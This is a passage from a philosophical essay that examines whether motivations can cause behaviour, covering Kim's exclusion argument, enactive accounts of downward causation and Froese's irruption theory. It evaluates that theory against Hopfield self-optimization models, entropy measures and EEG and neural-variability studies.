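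Heil's and Deacon's views are compatible, because an explanation can depend on how things are arranged even if the arrangement is not an extra thing. But abandoning levels does not answer Kim's argument, which concerns two properties of the same person. Even if Sid is a single process with no levels, we can still ask which of its properties cause his legs to move.

### Can a whole change its own parts?

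According to Mossio and colleagues, Kim found downward causation problematic when a whole acts on its own parts, and he asked whether this is supposed to happen at a single moment or over time. He did not object to cases where a large thing affects a small thing that is not part of it, as when blood vessels channel oxygen.

Suppose that at noon a pattern of activity across Sid's brain changes how one of his neurons is firing at noon. The pattern exists at noon only because his neurons, including that one, are firing as they are, and it would be slightly different if that neuron were firing differently. It is hard to see how the pattern could change the neuron's firing at the very moment when it depends on that firing.

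Enactive theorists can reply that the influence takes time:

```
At one moment:   neurons at noon  fix      pattern at noon
                 pattern at noon  changes  neurons at noon             circular

Over time:       neurons at noon  fix      pattern at noon
                 pattern at noon  changes  neurons a moment later      not circular
```

This removes the circularity and fits what happens in bodies, where today's circulation keeps alive the heart cells that will pump tomorrow's blood. But it does not answer the exclusion argument, which was already about causes that precede their effects.

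Mossio and colleagues do not rely on the reply about time. They think neither version is needed to explain how organisms work. When someone starts playing tennis and her heart speeds up, they would say that some constraints in her body acted on others, not that her whole body caused the change. Similarly, once a molecule in the heated liquid is circulating with its neighbours, its interactions with them explain its path without any further contribution from the whole convection cell. The cell helps to maintain itself only indirectly, by acting on the surrounding conditions that its molecules depend on. Mossio and colleagues know of no case so far that requires a whole to act on its own parts, but they leave open whether biologists will find one.

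According to a thesis by Fournier that argues against Thompson, *Mind in Life* answers Kim by embracing holism and denying that physics describes a hierarchy with a fundamental level. If no parts existed independently of the wholes they belong to, there would be no independent base to do all the causing. That would undermine a premise of Kim's argument, but this reply depends on a disputed interpretation of physics. The account in terms of constraints is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on that interpretation.

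### Is the goal idle?

Froese argues that if constraints explain everything a body does, then its goals as such explain none of it. Di Paolo and his colleagues moved value from a module in the brain to the organism as a whole, and Thompson and Varela moved consciousness from single neurons to a global pattern. But in each case a property of the body causes all the behavior, and we can describe that property without mentioning anything the organism wants. Froese therefore thinks that moving the cause to a higher level only moves the problem, because we still need to know how a motivation affects the body at that level. Cea agrees with this criticism.

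The best reply is that the goal is the organization. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, argue that an organism's organization is directed at an end because the effects of its activity help to bring about the conditions for its own existence. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) similarly calls the organism its own final cause, the old term for what something is for. The organization that exists now depends on activity that keeps it going, so staying alive is both what the organism's activity achieves and what makes further activity possible, and no future state has to act on the present. On this view, a description of how the constraints maintain one another is already a description of the goal, even if the word "goal" never appears. Froese's objection requires the organization and the motivation to be different things, but on this reply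 they are identical, as identity theorists hold that water and H₂O are.

Identifying the goal with the organization gives the goal effects, but it leaves open whether the organization has those effects *because* it is directed at an end. Since the 1890s, physiologists have kept hearts beating outside the body by pumping an oxygenated solution through the coronary arteries. Such a heart no longer helps to maintain the body that maintained it, but it contracts in much the same way. Being part of a self-maintaining organization therefore makes little difference to the next beat, though it matters greatly over a lifetime, since a heart outside such an organization would soon stop without a physiologist and a pump. The organization's being directed at an end explains why there is a working heart, while the muscle's present structure explains how it contracts.

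The same is true of Sid's more settled goals. If walking had not become part of a self-sustaining way of life, he would probably have given it up years ago and would not be on the hill today. His goal as a walker therefore matters to where he is, even if his neurons explain each stride. But the reply works less well for a passing intention. Suppose Sid sees a kite come down behind a wall and decides to go and look at it. This intention sustains nothing and will be gone in five minutes, and it seems artificial to identify it with the organization that keeps him alive or with any of his habits. An enactive theorist could say that the organization makes it possible for Sid to form such intentions, but this gives the causal role to his capacity for having goals, not to this particular intention. Froese concludes that enactive theorists should stop looking for motivation among the properties of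 the body and give up the assumption that the body completely determines what a person does.

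## Irruption theory: motivation as physical underdetermination

If motivation is not a property of the body, it seems even harder to see how wanting the view could move Sid's legs. Froese (2024), in *Irruption and Absorption*, calls this the hard problem of efficacy. The problem is how an agent's mental states, as mental states, could affect matter, which he separates from the question of how a body comes to have mental states. For example, neuroscientists commonly treat "place cells", which fire when an animal is in a particular spot, as representing that spot. Even if they are right, each spike affects the next neuron through its voltage and timing, and what the spike represents seems to have no effect. The problem also arises for simpler organisms, such as bacteria, if they have goals.

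Froese's irruption theory assumes that motivations affect behavior. Froese then asks what a physiologist would observe if physical causes did not fully determine that behavior.

### Three axioms and a hypothesis

The theory has three axioms:

1. Motivational efficacy: an agent's motivations, as such, affect the physical processes behind its behaviour.
2. Incomplete materiality: nobody can measure how motivations, as such, do this.
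3. Underdetermined materiality: those physical processes do not fully determine what the agent does.

Froese bases motivational efficacy mainly on first-person experience, since people find themselves acting because things matter to them. He bases incomplete materiality on observation from outside, because a physiologist who examines Sid's neurons finds only more physiology. These two axioms seem to conflict, since a cause that nobody can find seems not to exist. Froese answers that the physiologist's failure to find a motivation would count against it only if the physiology she found fully explained what Sid did, and according to underdetermined materiality, it doesn't. Experience doesn't contradict her findings either, because when Sid lifts a finger, he doesn't experience how his wish affects his nerves.

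That last observation also weakens the case for the first axiom. It seems to Sid that he climbs because he wants the view, but he cannot tell from this experience whether the wanting is distinct from every physical process. An identity theorist can accept that Sid has the experience and reject Froese's reading of it.

The third axiom must mean more than that physics is indeterministic. Froese treats complete causal closure as a form of determinism and cites quantum physics against it, but physical causes could still fix the chances of everything Sid's neurons do. For the theory to work, motivations must affect outcomes in a way that those chances do not already account for. *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction*, a later paper on the theory, places the axioms close to the libertarian tradition in the philosophy of free will, which holds that people act freely and that earlier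 physical causes do not determine those actions.

Froese derives from the axioms a working hypothesis that the more motivated an activity is, the less its material basis determines it. He thinks extra physical unpredictability accompanies a motivation's involvement, and he calls this unpredictability "irruption", from the Latin for a sudden or violent breaking in. Nobody could observe Sid's motivation in a recording of his brain, but the recording should be harder to predict from earlier ones.

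Froese proposes to measure this unpredictability as entropy. Suppose a neuron either fires or stays silent in each hundredth of a second, and let p be its chance of firing. Its entropy, H, is the average amount of information that an observer gains by finding out what it did:

```
H = p × log2(1/p) + (1 − p) × log2(1/(1 − p))

p = 0.9:   H = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits
p = 0.5:   H = 0.5 × 1     + 0.5 × 1     = 1 bit
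```

If the chance of firing is 0.9, an observer who always guesses "fires" is usually right, so the outcome adds little information, but at 0.5 any guess is right only half the time. If the chance were 0.9 while Sid's leg twitched in his sleep and 0.5 while he climbed on purpose, uncertainty would be 0.53 bits higher during the climb, which would fit the hypothesis.

But entropy measures how evenly the chances are spread, not how much a motivation has changed them. Suppose physics gave the neuron a 0.5 chance of firing and Sid's wish to climb raised it to 0.9. The wish would have made a considerable difference, and a useful one if the neuron helps to lift his leg, but the entropy would have fallen from 1 bit to 0.47. So a motivation that reliably produced the right movement would look like the opposite of an irruption. Froese's measure suits only motivations that make the body's activity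 less predictable, and he has to explain separately how that could help anyone climb.

### From disturbance to action

Froese's explanation consists of three theses about the living body. The irruption thesis is that the body is an incomplete system, open to motivations because its physical states leave some of its activity undetermined. The scalability thesis is that the body can amplify very small irruptions into changes large enough to affect behaviour. Froese thinks irruptions are probably tiny, since physiologists would presumably have noticed large ones. He borrows an example from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who imagined a cone balanced so exactly on its tip that the slightest disturbance would topple it. Real bodies aren't balanced so perfectly, but Froese points out that minute differences also grow into large ones in chaotic systems, and that the nervous system fluctuates at many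 scales.

Amplification explains how a small disturbance could matter, but not why the result would suit Sid's purposes. A falling cone can land in any direction. The attunement thesis is meant to fill this gap by claiming that the body responds to amplified irruptions in a way that fits its situation. Froese accepts that irruptions can loosen what the body is doing but cannot direct what it does next. Evolution, development and learning have shaped the body so that, once loosened, it tends to settle into an appropriate activity. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), proposed an early model of this kind. In his account of adaptation, an unstable system changes arbitrarily until it happens upon a stable arrangement.

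Froese offers no mechanism by which a motivation causes an irruption. He suspects that there could not be one, because motivation and matter are too different in kind for anyone to trace a process from one to the other. In the 2024 paper, he treats the mind as a "black box" coupled to the body. His example is stretching his arms to relieve a tense back. He argues that the wish to relieve the tension makes a real difference, so the stretch must involve physical changes that no one could derive from earlier physical causes, even in principle. He denies that this means giving up on scientific inquiry, because researchers can still measure the unpredictability.

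An anonymous reviewer of the 2023 paper asked whether irruptions were effects of a separate mind, as in Descartes, or merely random events. The reviewer argued that if motivations caused irruptions, the two should be correlated, so irruptions should not be random. Froese replied that irruptions are random only relative to past measurements of the body, and that they correlate with moments when motivation is more involved. He also rejected dualism, arguing that motivation and matter are both part of nature and not fully separable. Froese's reply explains how a disturbance could indicate *that* Sid is motivated, but not whether the disturbance would differ if Sid wanted something else.

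### The participation criterion

In *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami defend the black box by arguing that theories of purpose without one give purposes no role in producing behaviour. They propose a test, the participation criterion, under which it must be possible in principle to distinguish behaviour directed at an end from other behaviour by measurement. The measured difference must not rest on physiological factors that already have a sufficient explanation of their own.

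Sid is one of their examples. If his intention is a pattern of constraints on his neural activity, a physiologist can look for the pattern, so the account meets the first part of the test. It fails the part about independent explanations because, as Froese objects, constraints leave the goal with no causal role.

Froese and colleagues apply the test to two theories that ground purpose in thermodynamics. According to the first, Rod Swenson's law of maximum entropy production, a system takes whichever available path increases entropy fastest. Entropy rises as energy spreads out and becomes less available for work. On his view, circulating cells form in a heated liquid because they carry heat away more quickly, and living things are a more elaborate case of the same tendency.

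But an organism that used up its energy as fast as it could would soon die. Swenson recognizes that living things can delay using energy and draw on what they have stored to reach distant sources. A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn, for example, is not releasing their energy by the quickest route. But the law applies only to the paths available at the moment, so it cannot explain storing energy by its later benefit. Froese and colleagues therefore think Swenson has yet to explain how such storage began. Even if he could, his theory would fail the participation criterion, because it identifies an organism's striving with a universal physical tendency. That tendency would explain everything the organism did, so calling it a goal would add nothing to the explanation.

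The second theory is Terrence Deacon's. His hypothetical "autogen" combines two chemical processes, one in which molecules speed up each other's production and one in which molecules assemble themselves into a shell. Each process creates conditions the other needs and keeps the other from running to exhaustion. The result is a fairly inert structure that can restart both processes when conditions allow. Deacon regards this disposition as directed at the future.

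Froese and colleagues consider the autogen an advance because it doesn't simply burn through its resources. But it has the opposite problem, since it becomes inert unless something outside sets it going. It also fails the criterion, because the physics of constrained energy release completely determines what its molecules do. Deacon would not regard this as a defect, since he thinks a good model should contain no black boxes. He and Tyrone Cashman write that absences, such as a goal not yet achieved, do no work themselves. Froese and colleagues reply that the lack of a physiological explanation is what would justify appealing to a goal, though only as a last resort.

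Their criterion is much less neutral than it sounds. They are not quite right that nobody can tell the presence of a purpose from its absence if purposes supervene on physical processes and those processes are causally complete. If Sid's intention supervenes on his brain, he could not lack it without some physical difference, which a physiologist could in principle find. But she could not distinguish an intention that has effects of its own from one that merely accompanies its realizer, which is the point Baumgartner made about experiments on mental causes.

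The requirement that purposes make a difference with no sufficient physiological explanation rules out every theory that accepts closure. A difference-making theorist would reject this requirement, because an effect with a sufficient physical explanation can still depend on a purpose. Deacon's and Swenson's failure to meet it therefore shows that they have not given purposes a role outside physics, which neither of them set out to do.

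Froese and colleagues also suggest a "dynamic exclusion principle" that purposes and physiology cannot both be causes at the same moment within a living system. They thus accept something like Kim's exclusion principle but allow the purpose to sometimes be the cause. This avoids overdetermination. It also makes it important to know which of the two is the cause when Sid's behaviour takes a form that suits his goal.

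### A network that benefits from being disturbed

Froese's main evidence that arbitrary disturbances can lead to fitting behaviour is a computer model that Richard Watson and colleagues introduced in 2009, which Froese calls the self-optimization model. It uses a Hopfield network, whose nodes are each in state +1 or −1. Every pair of nodes has a weighted connection, which represents a constraint that the two should match if the weight is positive and differ if it is negative.

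Weber, Guckelsberger and Froese (2025), in *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks*, describe how the network settles. The program picks a node at random, multiplies the state of every other node by the weight connecting them, and adds up the results. If the sum is negative, the node becomes −1, and otherwise it becomes +1. In symbols, where sᵢ is the state of node *i* and wᵢⱼ is the weight between nodes *i* and *j*:

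```
Update:   sᵢ becomes −1 if Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × sⱼ is negative, and +1 otherwise
Energy:   E = −½ × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × sᵢ × sⱼ
```

The energy is a score for how badly the network violates its constraints, not the physical energy in Sid's muscles, and lower is better. If the weights are symmetric and no node connects to itself, an update never raises this score. The part of the energy that depends on node *i* is −sᵢ multiplied by the sum in the update rule. Giving sᵢ the same sign as that sum makes this part as low as possible. The network therefore ends up in an attractor, a state that further updates leave unchanged.

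An attractor may still be a poor solution. This can happen in a four-node network with a weight of 1 between nodes 1 and 2 and between nodes 3 and 4, and a weight of 0.1 between every other pair.

```
                   Nodes 1, 2    Nodes 3, 4    Energy
All four match     +1, +1        +1, +1        −(1 + 1 + 0.4) = −2.4
Pairs opposed      +1, +1        −1, −1        −(1 + 1 − 0.4) = −1.6

Sum for node 1 when the pairs are opposed:  1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8
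```

The network would satisfy all its constraints if the four nodes matched. But once the pairs are opposed, the sum for node 1 is positive, so the node stays at +1, and the other three keep their values for the same reason. The network could improve only if two nodes changed together, and the rule changes only one at a time.

The self-optimization model adds random resets and learning. According to *Self-Optimization in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, the basic procedure has three steps. The program sets every node to a random state, lets the network relax into an attractor, and then adjusts the weights slightly in favour of that attractor. It repeats this many times. The adjustment is a form of Hebbian learning, after the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together:

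```
Learning:   wᵢⱼ becomes wᵢⱼ + α × sᵢ × sⱼ
```

The weight between two nodes rises by a small amount, the learning rate α, if the nodes match, and falls by α if they differ. Suppose two nodes match in 700 of the first 1,000 attractors and differ in the other 300. Their weight then rises by a total of 400α, whereas the weight of a pair that matches half the time has no net change. The network thus gradually accumulates the relations that its attractors have in common.

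This helps because the attractors are not equally easy to reach. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* reports that when constraints hold between pairs of nodes, better solutions can generally be reached from more starting states. Random resets therefore tend to bring the network to good solutions more often, and the features those solutions share influence the weights more. The altered weights make those features even more likely after the next reset. Over time, the network can combine features that appeared separately and reach an attractor it has never visited.

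Learning has to be slow for this to work. *Neural coordination can be enhanced by occasional interruption of normal firing patterns* (2014) explains that a small learning rate (α) lets the network visit many attractors before any of them dominates. With a large α, the first attractor would reshape all the weights at once, and the network could become stuck there even if it was a poor solution. *Evolutionary Connectionism* describes the model as combining two familiar abilities of Hopfield networks, remembering patterns and solving problems with constraints, on different timescales.

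Weber, Koch and Froese (2022), in *Scaling up the self-optimization model by means of on-the-fly computation of weights*, tested a network of 100 nodes divided into 20 groups of five. Weights were 1 or −1 within a group and 0.1 or −0.1 between groups. They ran the network from 1,000 resets without learning, 1,000 with learning and 1,000 after learning. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and during learning the program changed the weights at every step, with the learning rate α set at one millionth. The weight between two nodes that always matched would therefore have increased by 1,000 × 1,000 × 0.000001 = 1, as much as the strongest original weight.

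Before learning, the network ended at different energies depending on where it started. After learning, it reached a lower energy from any starting state, in an attractor it had not visited before. The researchers always calculated this energy from the original weights, since learning might otherwise have appeared to improve the network merely by changing the problem it was solving. A network of 10,000 nodes behaved similarly.

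*Unsupervised Learning Facilitates Neural Coordination Across the Functional Clusters* describes a similar test on the wiring of the nematode *C. elegans*. Each group of neurons tended to become better coordinated during learning, and some reached energies that had not appeared earlier. There were two exceptions, including a group that settled on a good energy it had already reached without learning. Weber, Guckelsberger and Froese point out that in artificial networks, too, the final attractor may not be the best solution to the original problem, depending on the original weights and the learning rate.

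Froese interprets a reset as an approximation of an irruption at its largest scale. Motivations push the body out of its current state, relaxation brings it into a new one, and the body's history makes the new state increasingly likely to be a good one. The model shows that undirected disturbances can help a system satisfy its constraints better over time, which answers the suspicion that noise could only do harm.

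### What the resets contribute

Cea objects that the model's success can be explained without motivations. The network improves because it alternates between disturbance and relaxation and because earlier attractors leave traces in its weights. These are structural and dynamical properties. Cea points out that Froese had found the same fault with order parameters.

This matters because a libertarian has to answer the luck objection. If Sid's physical state leaves open whether he goes up or down the hill, and nothing else settles it, then his doing what he wants seems to be luck. Froese claims to have met a double challenge: to deny that physical causes completely determine behaviour, and to do so without making behaviour random. Cea concludes that he has met only half of it. The model shows how appropriate behaviour can follow from random disturbances, but motivation plays no part in making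 the behaviour appropriate.

The reviewer who asked about dualism also doubted that computer models were relevant, since ordinary programs are deterministic. Froese answered that he uses them as thought experiments about the effects of random-looking disturbances, so it doesn't matter whether their source is deterministic. This is a reasonable defence of the simulations, but it also strengthens Cea's case, because it means that a number generator could replace Sid's motivation without any loss to the network.

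The model's nearest equivalent of a goal also fits the theory poorly. The original weights define the problem before any reset takes place and determine which outcomes count as better or worse, so they are the closest thing the network has to a goal. But they are part of the network's structure, while Froese assigns motivation to the resets, which are the same whatever the problem.

Cea recommends a pluralistic approach, in which causal explanations include motivations alongside physical factors at other levels. For example, he cites researchers who argue that how a psychedelic experience feels contributes to its lasting benefits, in addition to the drug's effects on the brain. He also suggests starting with the background feeling of being alive, which inclines an organism to act or rest, and to keep its present state or change it. A pleasant feeling of relaxation, for example, would dispose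 someone to stay still. This approach takes the content of a motivation into account, since what Sid feels is supposed to bear on what he does. But Kim's question still applies, because the feeling presumably has a physical basis that also disposes him to stay still. Pluralism about explanations does not by itself settle whether the feeling and its physical basis are both causes.

### Why does wanting to climb lead to climbing?

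Froese accepts that people do not directly control which action they perform. In the 2024 paper, he writes that motivation widens the range of possible actions, while the body's tendencies and what the surroundings allow determine which one occurs. A suitable history ensures that the person usually does what they intended. When Sid wants to reach the top, this desire makes his present activity less fixed, and because he has walked in hills for years, his body readily turns uphill when he sees a path.

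This would explain why his behaviour is generally sensible, but it doesn't explain how it could follow what he wants on a particular day. Suppose that half the time he wants to go up to the summit and half the time he wants to go down to the village, and that he is standing at the same fork in the path. Three arrangements are possible:

| What happens at the fork | Chance of going up when he wants the summit | Chance of going up when he wants the village | Entropy of the choice | Information the choice carries about what he wants |
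|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit takes him up | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits | None |
| Motivation adds noise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | None |
| He goes where he wants | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

An observer who records only how often Sid goes up cannot tell the last two rows apart, and in both cases can predict his choice no better than a coin toss. But in the row with added noise, Sid ends up in the wrong place half the time, while in the last row his path depends entirely on his goal. High entropy allows a choice to express what he wants, but noise alone does not make it do so.

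Froese can say that Sid's body determines where he goes. Sid's history has attuned him to both destinations, so some cue must make the summit more attractive today. His surroundings are the same on both days, so they cannot supply the cue, but a difference in his brain could, such as the trace left by his decision at breakfast. His choice would then fit his wish, but the trace would determine which destination he chose. If no bodily difference corresponds to what he wants, and the disturbance has no direction, he is equally likely to go up on either day. So on Froese's account, the strength of a motivation may affect how variable Sid's behaviour is, but *what* he wants affects where he goes only through his body and its history.

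The dynamic exclusion principle makes this worse. If purposes and physiology cannot be causes at the same moment, Sid's purpose acts during the disturbance and his physiology acts while his body settles. But his movements take on the form of a climb during the settling, so his purpose is not acting as a cause at the stage it was supposed to explain.

A better reply is that undirected disturbances can produce directed behaviour if their timing depends on how well things are going. A bacterium's random tumbles help it reach sugar because it tumbles less often when it is heading towards the sugar. Ashby's arbitrary changes work in a similar way, since they occur when the system is unstable and stop once it is stable.

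Suppose that four paths leave a clearing, only one of them goes to the summit, and each disturbance sends Sid along one of the four at random. If disturbances stop once he is on the right path, his chance of finding it grows with every try. If they continue regardless, it does not:

```
Disturbance stops on the right path:    chance after 10 tries = 1 − (3/4)^10 = 0.94
Disturbance continues regardless:       chance after 10 tries = 1/4
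```

Here his wanting the summit makes a difference to where he ends up, even though no single disturbance points uphill. If he had wanted the village, the disturbances would have stopped on another path. If motivations worked like this, Froese could say that they have effects because of what they are about.

He would have to change the theory to say so. The resets in the standard model don't depend on whether the network has reached a good attractor, so the model's success is no evidence for this kind of control. The timing of irruptions would also have to carry information about Sid's goal, and some process would have to compare that goal with the path he is on. In a bacterium, a chemical pathway adjusts the rate of tumbling. If something similar happens in Sid's brain, a physiologist can explain the timing, and under the participation criterion, that explanation counts against his goal.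 If nothing similar happens, the comparison takes place inside the black box, and the hard problem of efficacy remains unsolved.

### Absorption

Froese's 2024 paper adds an influence in the reverse direction, from body to mind, which he calls absorption. When this happens, as when a tense back causes discomfort, he expects physical activity to show an unpredictable *loss* of variety. Researchers could estimate this loss by measuring how far a recording of the activity can be compressed. Froese does not intend absorption to explain why there is any experience at all, since he thinks no physical account could make that intelligible.

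He infers that acting and perceiving have opposite effects on the body, and therefore work best in different parts of the brain or at different times. But Sid watches the path while he climbs it, so an irruption could raise the entropy of his neural activity while absorption lowers it. Unless researchers can measure the two effects separately, strong motivation could be compatible with a rise, a fall or no change in entropy.

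## Does neural unpredictability track motivation?

Brain activity is less varied in dreamless sleep than in waking life, and more varied than usual under psychedelic drugs. Froese counts both findings as support for irruption theory, because he assumes that a person's level of consciousness sets a minimum for how motivated they are. He also cites studies in which neural activity became more variable when people had to classify sounds they could barely hear or track more features at once. According to *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction*, all cognitive tasks raise neural entropy above its resting level, especially those that involve coordinating movements, making decisions or seeking rewards.

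These findings fit the theory, but they have other explanations. Someone lying still in a scanner on a psychedelic is not obviously more motivated than someone running for a bus. Tasks also differ from rest in how alert people are and how hard they work. Froese himself says in Big Think's *Consciousness may be more than the brain’s output* that "effort of all kinds" goes with more entropy production in the brain. To support his hypothesis over an explanation based on effort, researchers would have to find more entropy in people who care more but are not trying harder.

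### Estimating entropy from a recording

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp that come from large numbers of neurons. One common way to measure how unpredictable such a recording is, Lempel-Ziv complexity, starts by turning it into 0s and 1s, for example by writing 1 whenever the voltage is above its median. A program then cuts the sequence into pieces, ending each piece as soon as it forms a stretch that has not occurred before:

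```
Regular:     0 | 1 | 01010101010101                3 pieces
Irregular:   0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0101 | 1100 | 1    7 pieces
```

Both sequences have eight 0s and eight 1s, so counting symbols would give each an entropy of 1 bit per symbol. But the regular sequence repeats, so its third piece keeps matching earlier symbols and runs to the end.

The entropy rate captures the same difference. It is the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains once we know all the earlier ones. It is zero for endless alternation and 1 bit per toss for a fair coin. The entropy rate is close to the unpredictability Froese proposes to measure.

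Any such estimate depends on what the researchers recorded. Suppose that neuron A fires exactly when neuron B fired a moment earlier, and that B fires at random half the time. With an electrode on A alone, A's entropy rate is 1 bit. With a second electrode on B, the uncertainty about A falls to zero, although nothing in the brain has changed. In general:

```
uncertainty given the recording
      =  uncertainty given the complete physical past
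      +  what the unrecorded part of that past would add to the prediction
```

Froese's hypothesis concerns the first term on the right because it is about intrinsic unpredictability, which does not depend on how anyone measures it. An EEG recording measures only the sum of the two terms. If Sid's entropy rises when he cares about something, the extra could come from hormones, tense scalp muscles or neurons that the electrodes missed. A computer's random-number generator can produce a sequence with nearly the highest possible Lempel-Ziv complexity even though its program determines every digit. Better recordings can reduce the second term, but researchers could never be sure they had eliminated it. The first term would also include any ordinary quantum chance, not just irruptions.

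### Choices with and without consequences

Researchers can still compare choices that matter to people with choices that don't. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* describes an experiment in which people chose between non-profit organizations. Their choices affected a $1,000 donation in the deliberate trials but not in the arbitrary ones. The readiness potential is a slow build-up of voltage that usually precedes movements people make on their own initiative. The researchers found it before arbitrary choices but not before deliberate ones.

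Milan Rybar re-analysed EEG data from a donation task with the same contrast and presented the results at a conference that Froese chaired at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST). According to his abstract in OIST's *ECogS 2025 International Conference on Embodied Cognitive Science* (2025), brain activity after the options appeared had higher entropy and complexity when the choice was deliberate. This is the closest thing to a direct test so far, and the result is what Froese would predict.

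But someone whose choice will affect a donation also has reason to read the names more carefully, remember what she knows about each organization and compare them. She may be more alert too. Any of these could make her brain activity more varied, and the abstract does not report how much of the difference remains after accounting for these factors.

Entropy can also rise because people change their strategy. *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias* reports that entropy over frontal areas increased when people became readier to report that they had detected something. Its explanation is that less constrained activity helps the brain detect unpredictable events. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) argues that three accounts of intrinsic motivation are versions of one principle, that organisms maximize entropy within constraints.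 If so, curiosity could make an organism less predictable even if physical causes fully determined what it did.

### Noise that sets the moment of action

The readiness potential became famous in the 1980s, when the physiologist Benjamin Libet found that it began before people reported having decided to move. Many readers concluded that the brain decides first and the person finds out later. Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene (2012) offered a different explanation in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*. In their model, a level of activity, x, changes in small time steps, and a movement begins when x reaches a threshold:

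```
change in x = (I − k × x) × Δt + c × ξ × √Δt
```

I is a steady input that comes from having agreed to move at some point, and k is the rate at which activity leaks away. The last term is noise, where ξ is a new random number at each step and c sets the size of the fluctuations. Without noise, x would settle at I/k. With the made-up values I = 0.1 and k = 0.5, that is 0.2, so x would never reach a threshold of 0.3. With noise, x wanders around 0.2 until a run of upward fluctuations carries it over the threshold.

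The model also explains the slow build-up. Researchers align many recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity before it. This selects stretches in which x happened to be rising, so the average is a smooth ramp even if no decision was made at its start.

This raises the question of whether the person or the noise started the movement. Froese quotes a later challenge to explain how, if the agent is the source of the action, the noisy trigger could be "part of or attributable to the agent". He answers that irruptions meet this requirement by definition. But defining irruptions this way does not show that the fluctuations in Schurger's model are irruptions. Froese also says that random fluctuations increase around the start of a movement, whereas c stays constant in the 2012 model. The level x is high when a movement starts because movements start only when x is high.

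A less demanding answer is that we can attribute a movement to Sid without treating the noise that triggers it as an expression of what he wants. Suppose he is resting on a rock and has decided to get up sometime in the next few minutes. He leaves the exact moment open, and a fluctuation in his motor system settles it. The fluctuation gets him to his feet only because his decision has already brought x near the threshold. If causes are difference-makers, his decision explains why he gets up, and the noise explains why he does so now rather than ten seconds later.

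The donation experiment makes Froese's interpretation harder to defend. Its researchers built a similar model and concluded that accumulating noise drives arbitrary choices but not deliberate ones. Noise would then influence people's choices most when they have little reason to care about the outcome. Rybar found the opposite pattern for EEG entropy, so this entropy is probably different from the noise that triggers a movement, and evidence about one does not automatically support claims about the other.

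### Neurons that become more consistent

Mark Churchland and colleagues (2006), in *Neural variability in premotor cortex provides a signature of motor preparation*, found that neurons' firing became less variable as monkeys got ready to act. Three monkeys saw a target, waited for a signal and then reached for the target. The researchers compared each neuron's firing across many trials with the same target. Between the target's appearance and the start of the reach, this variability fell by an average of 34 per cent, even where the average firing rate hardly changed. The monkeys also tended to react faster on trials in which firing was less variable. Churchland and colleagues suggested that preparing a movement brings firing rates to the values the movement requires.

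This result seems to count against irruption theory. On the simplest reading of Froese's hypothesis, a monkey's neurons should become less predictable when it acquires a goal, but these became more predictable, as we would expect if goals work by constraining neural activity. Pooling data across targets could mislead here, as with Sid at the fork in the path, because neurons that closely follow the monkey's goal may still vary greatly from one target to another.

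Froese could reply in at least three ways:

| Reply | What it implies | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The irruption is brief, and variability falls as the body settles | A burst of variability when the goal appears | Variability was already high before the target appeared and then fell |
| Firing rates became consistent, but the exact timing of spikes became less predictable | Higher entropy of spike timing during preparation | Nobody has shown that this happened |
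| The monkey was perceiving the target, and absorption reduces variety | Lower entropy whenever perception dominates | Researchers need a separate measure of absorption |

The second reply is the most promising, because researchers could check it with the same kind of recordings. Choosing whichever of the three replies suits each result would make the theory untestable, since any result would fit it. To avoid this, Froese would have to specify before an experiment where and when the rise should occur, and in which measure.

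### Two brains at once

Researchers can record EEG from two people while they interact, a method called hyperscanning. They usually look for phase synchrony, which is high if the rhythms in the two brains keep a constant timing relative to each other. One measure is the phase-locking value:

```
PLV = |(1/N) × Σ e^(i(φA − φB))|
```

Here φA and φB are the positions of the two rhythms in their cycles, and the sum runs over N moments or trials. The value is 1 if the difference between φA and φB never changes and close to 0 if the difference is spread evenly around the cycle, much like the order parameter for the clapping audience.

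In *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction*, Froese, Chen Lam Loh and Finda Putri predict that people's brains will be less synchronized, on average, when they are more involved with each other. If involvement raises the entropy of each brain, the two brains should be harder to synchronize. Most researchers in this field instead expect synchrony to increase with engagement.

To test this, they simulated two "brains" of ten oscillators each instead of recording from people, and ran the simulation 1,000 times in each of two conditions. When they widened the range of the oscillators' natural frequencies from 39–41 to 30–50, the average correlation between the brains fell from 0.32 to 0.045. This shows that more varied oscillators synchronize less, which is how such models generally behave. They assumed from the start that involvement makes a brain's rhythms more varied.

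Froese, Loh and Putri take their main human example from other researchers' work on musicians who had to adapt to an unexpected change in a duet. *Exploring Interbrain Synchronization Dynamics in Challenging Duo Piano Performances*, a summary from the EEG equipment maker Brain Products, appears to describe the same study. Twenty amateur pianists took part, including four who worked with the researchers and deliberately disrupted the timing. After exclusions, the analysis covered 17 people in 13 duos. Froese, Loh and Putri report that synchrony between the players' brains was relatively high just after a disruption and relatively low while the players got back in time.

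They think social involvement dropped when one player broke away and rose again when both worked to realign. But a disruption could just as well have made the players pay closer attention to each other, in which case synchrony rose with involvement. Without a separate measure of the players' involvement at each moment, the recordings are consistent with both interpretations.

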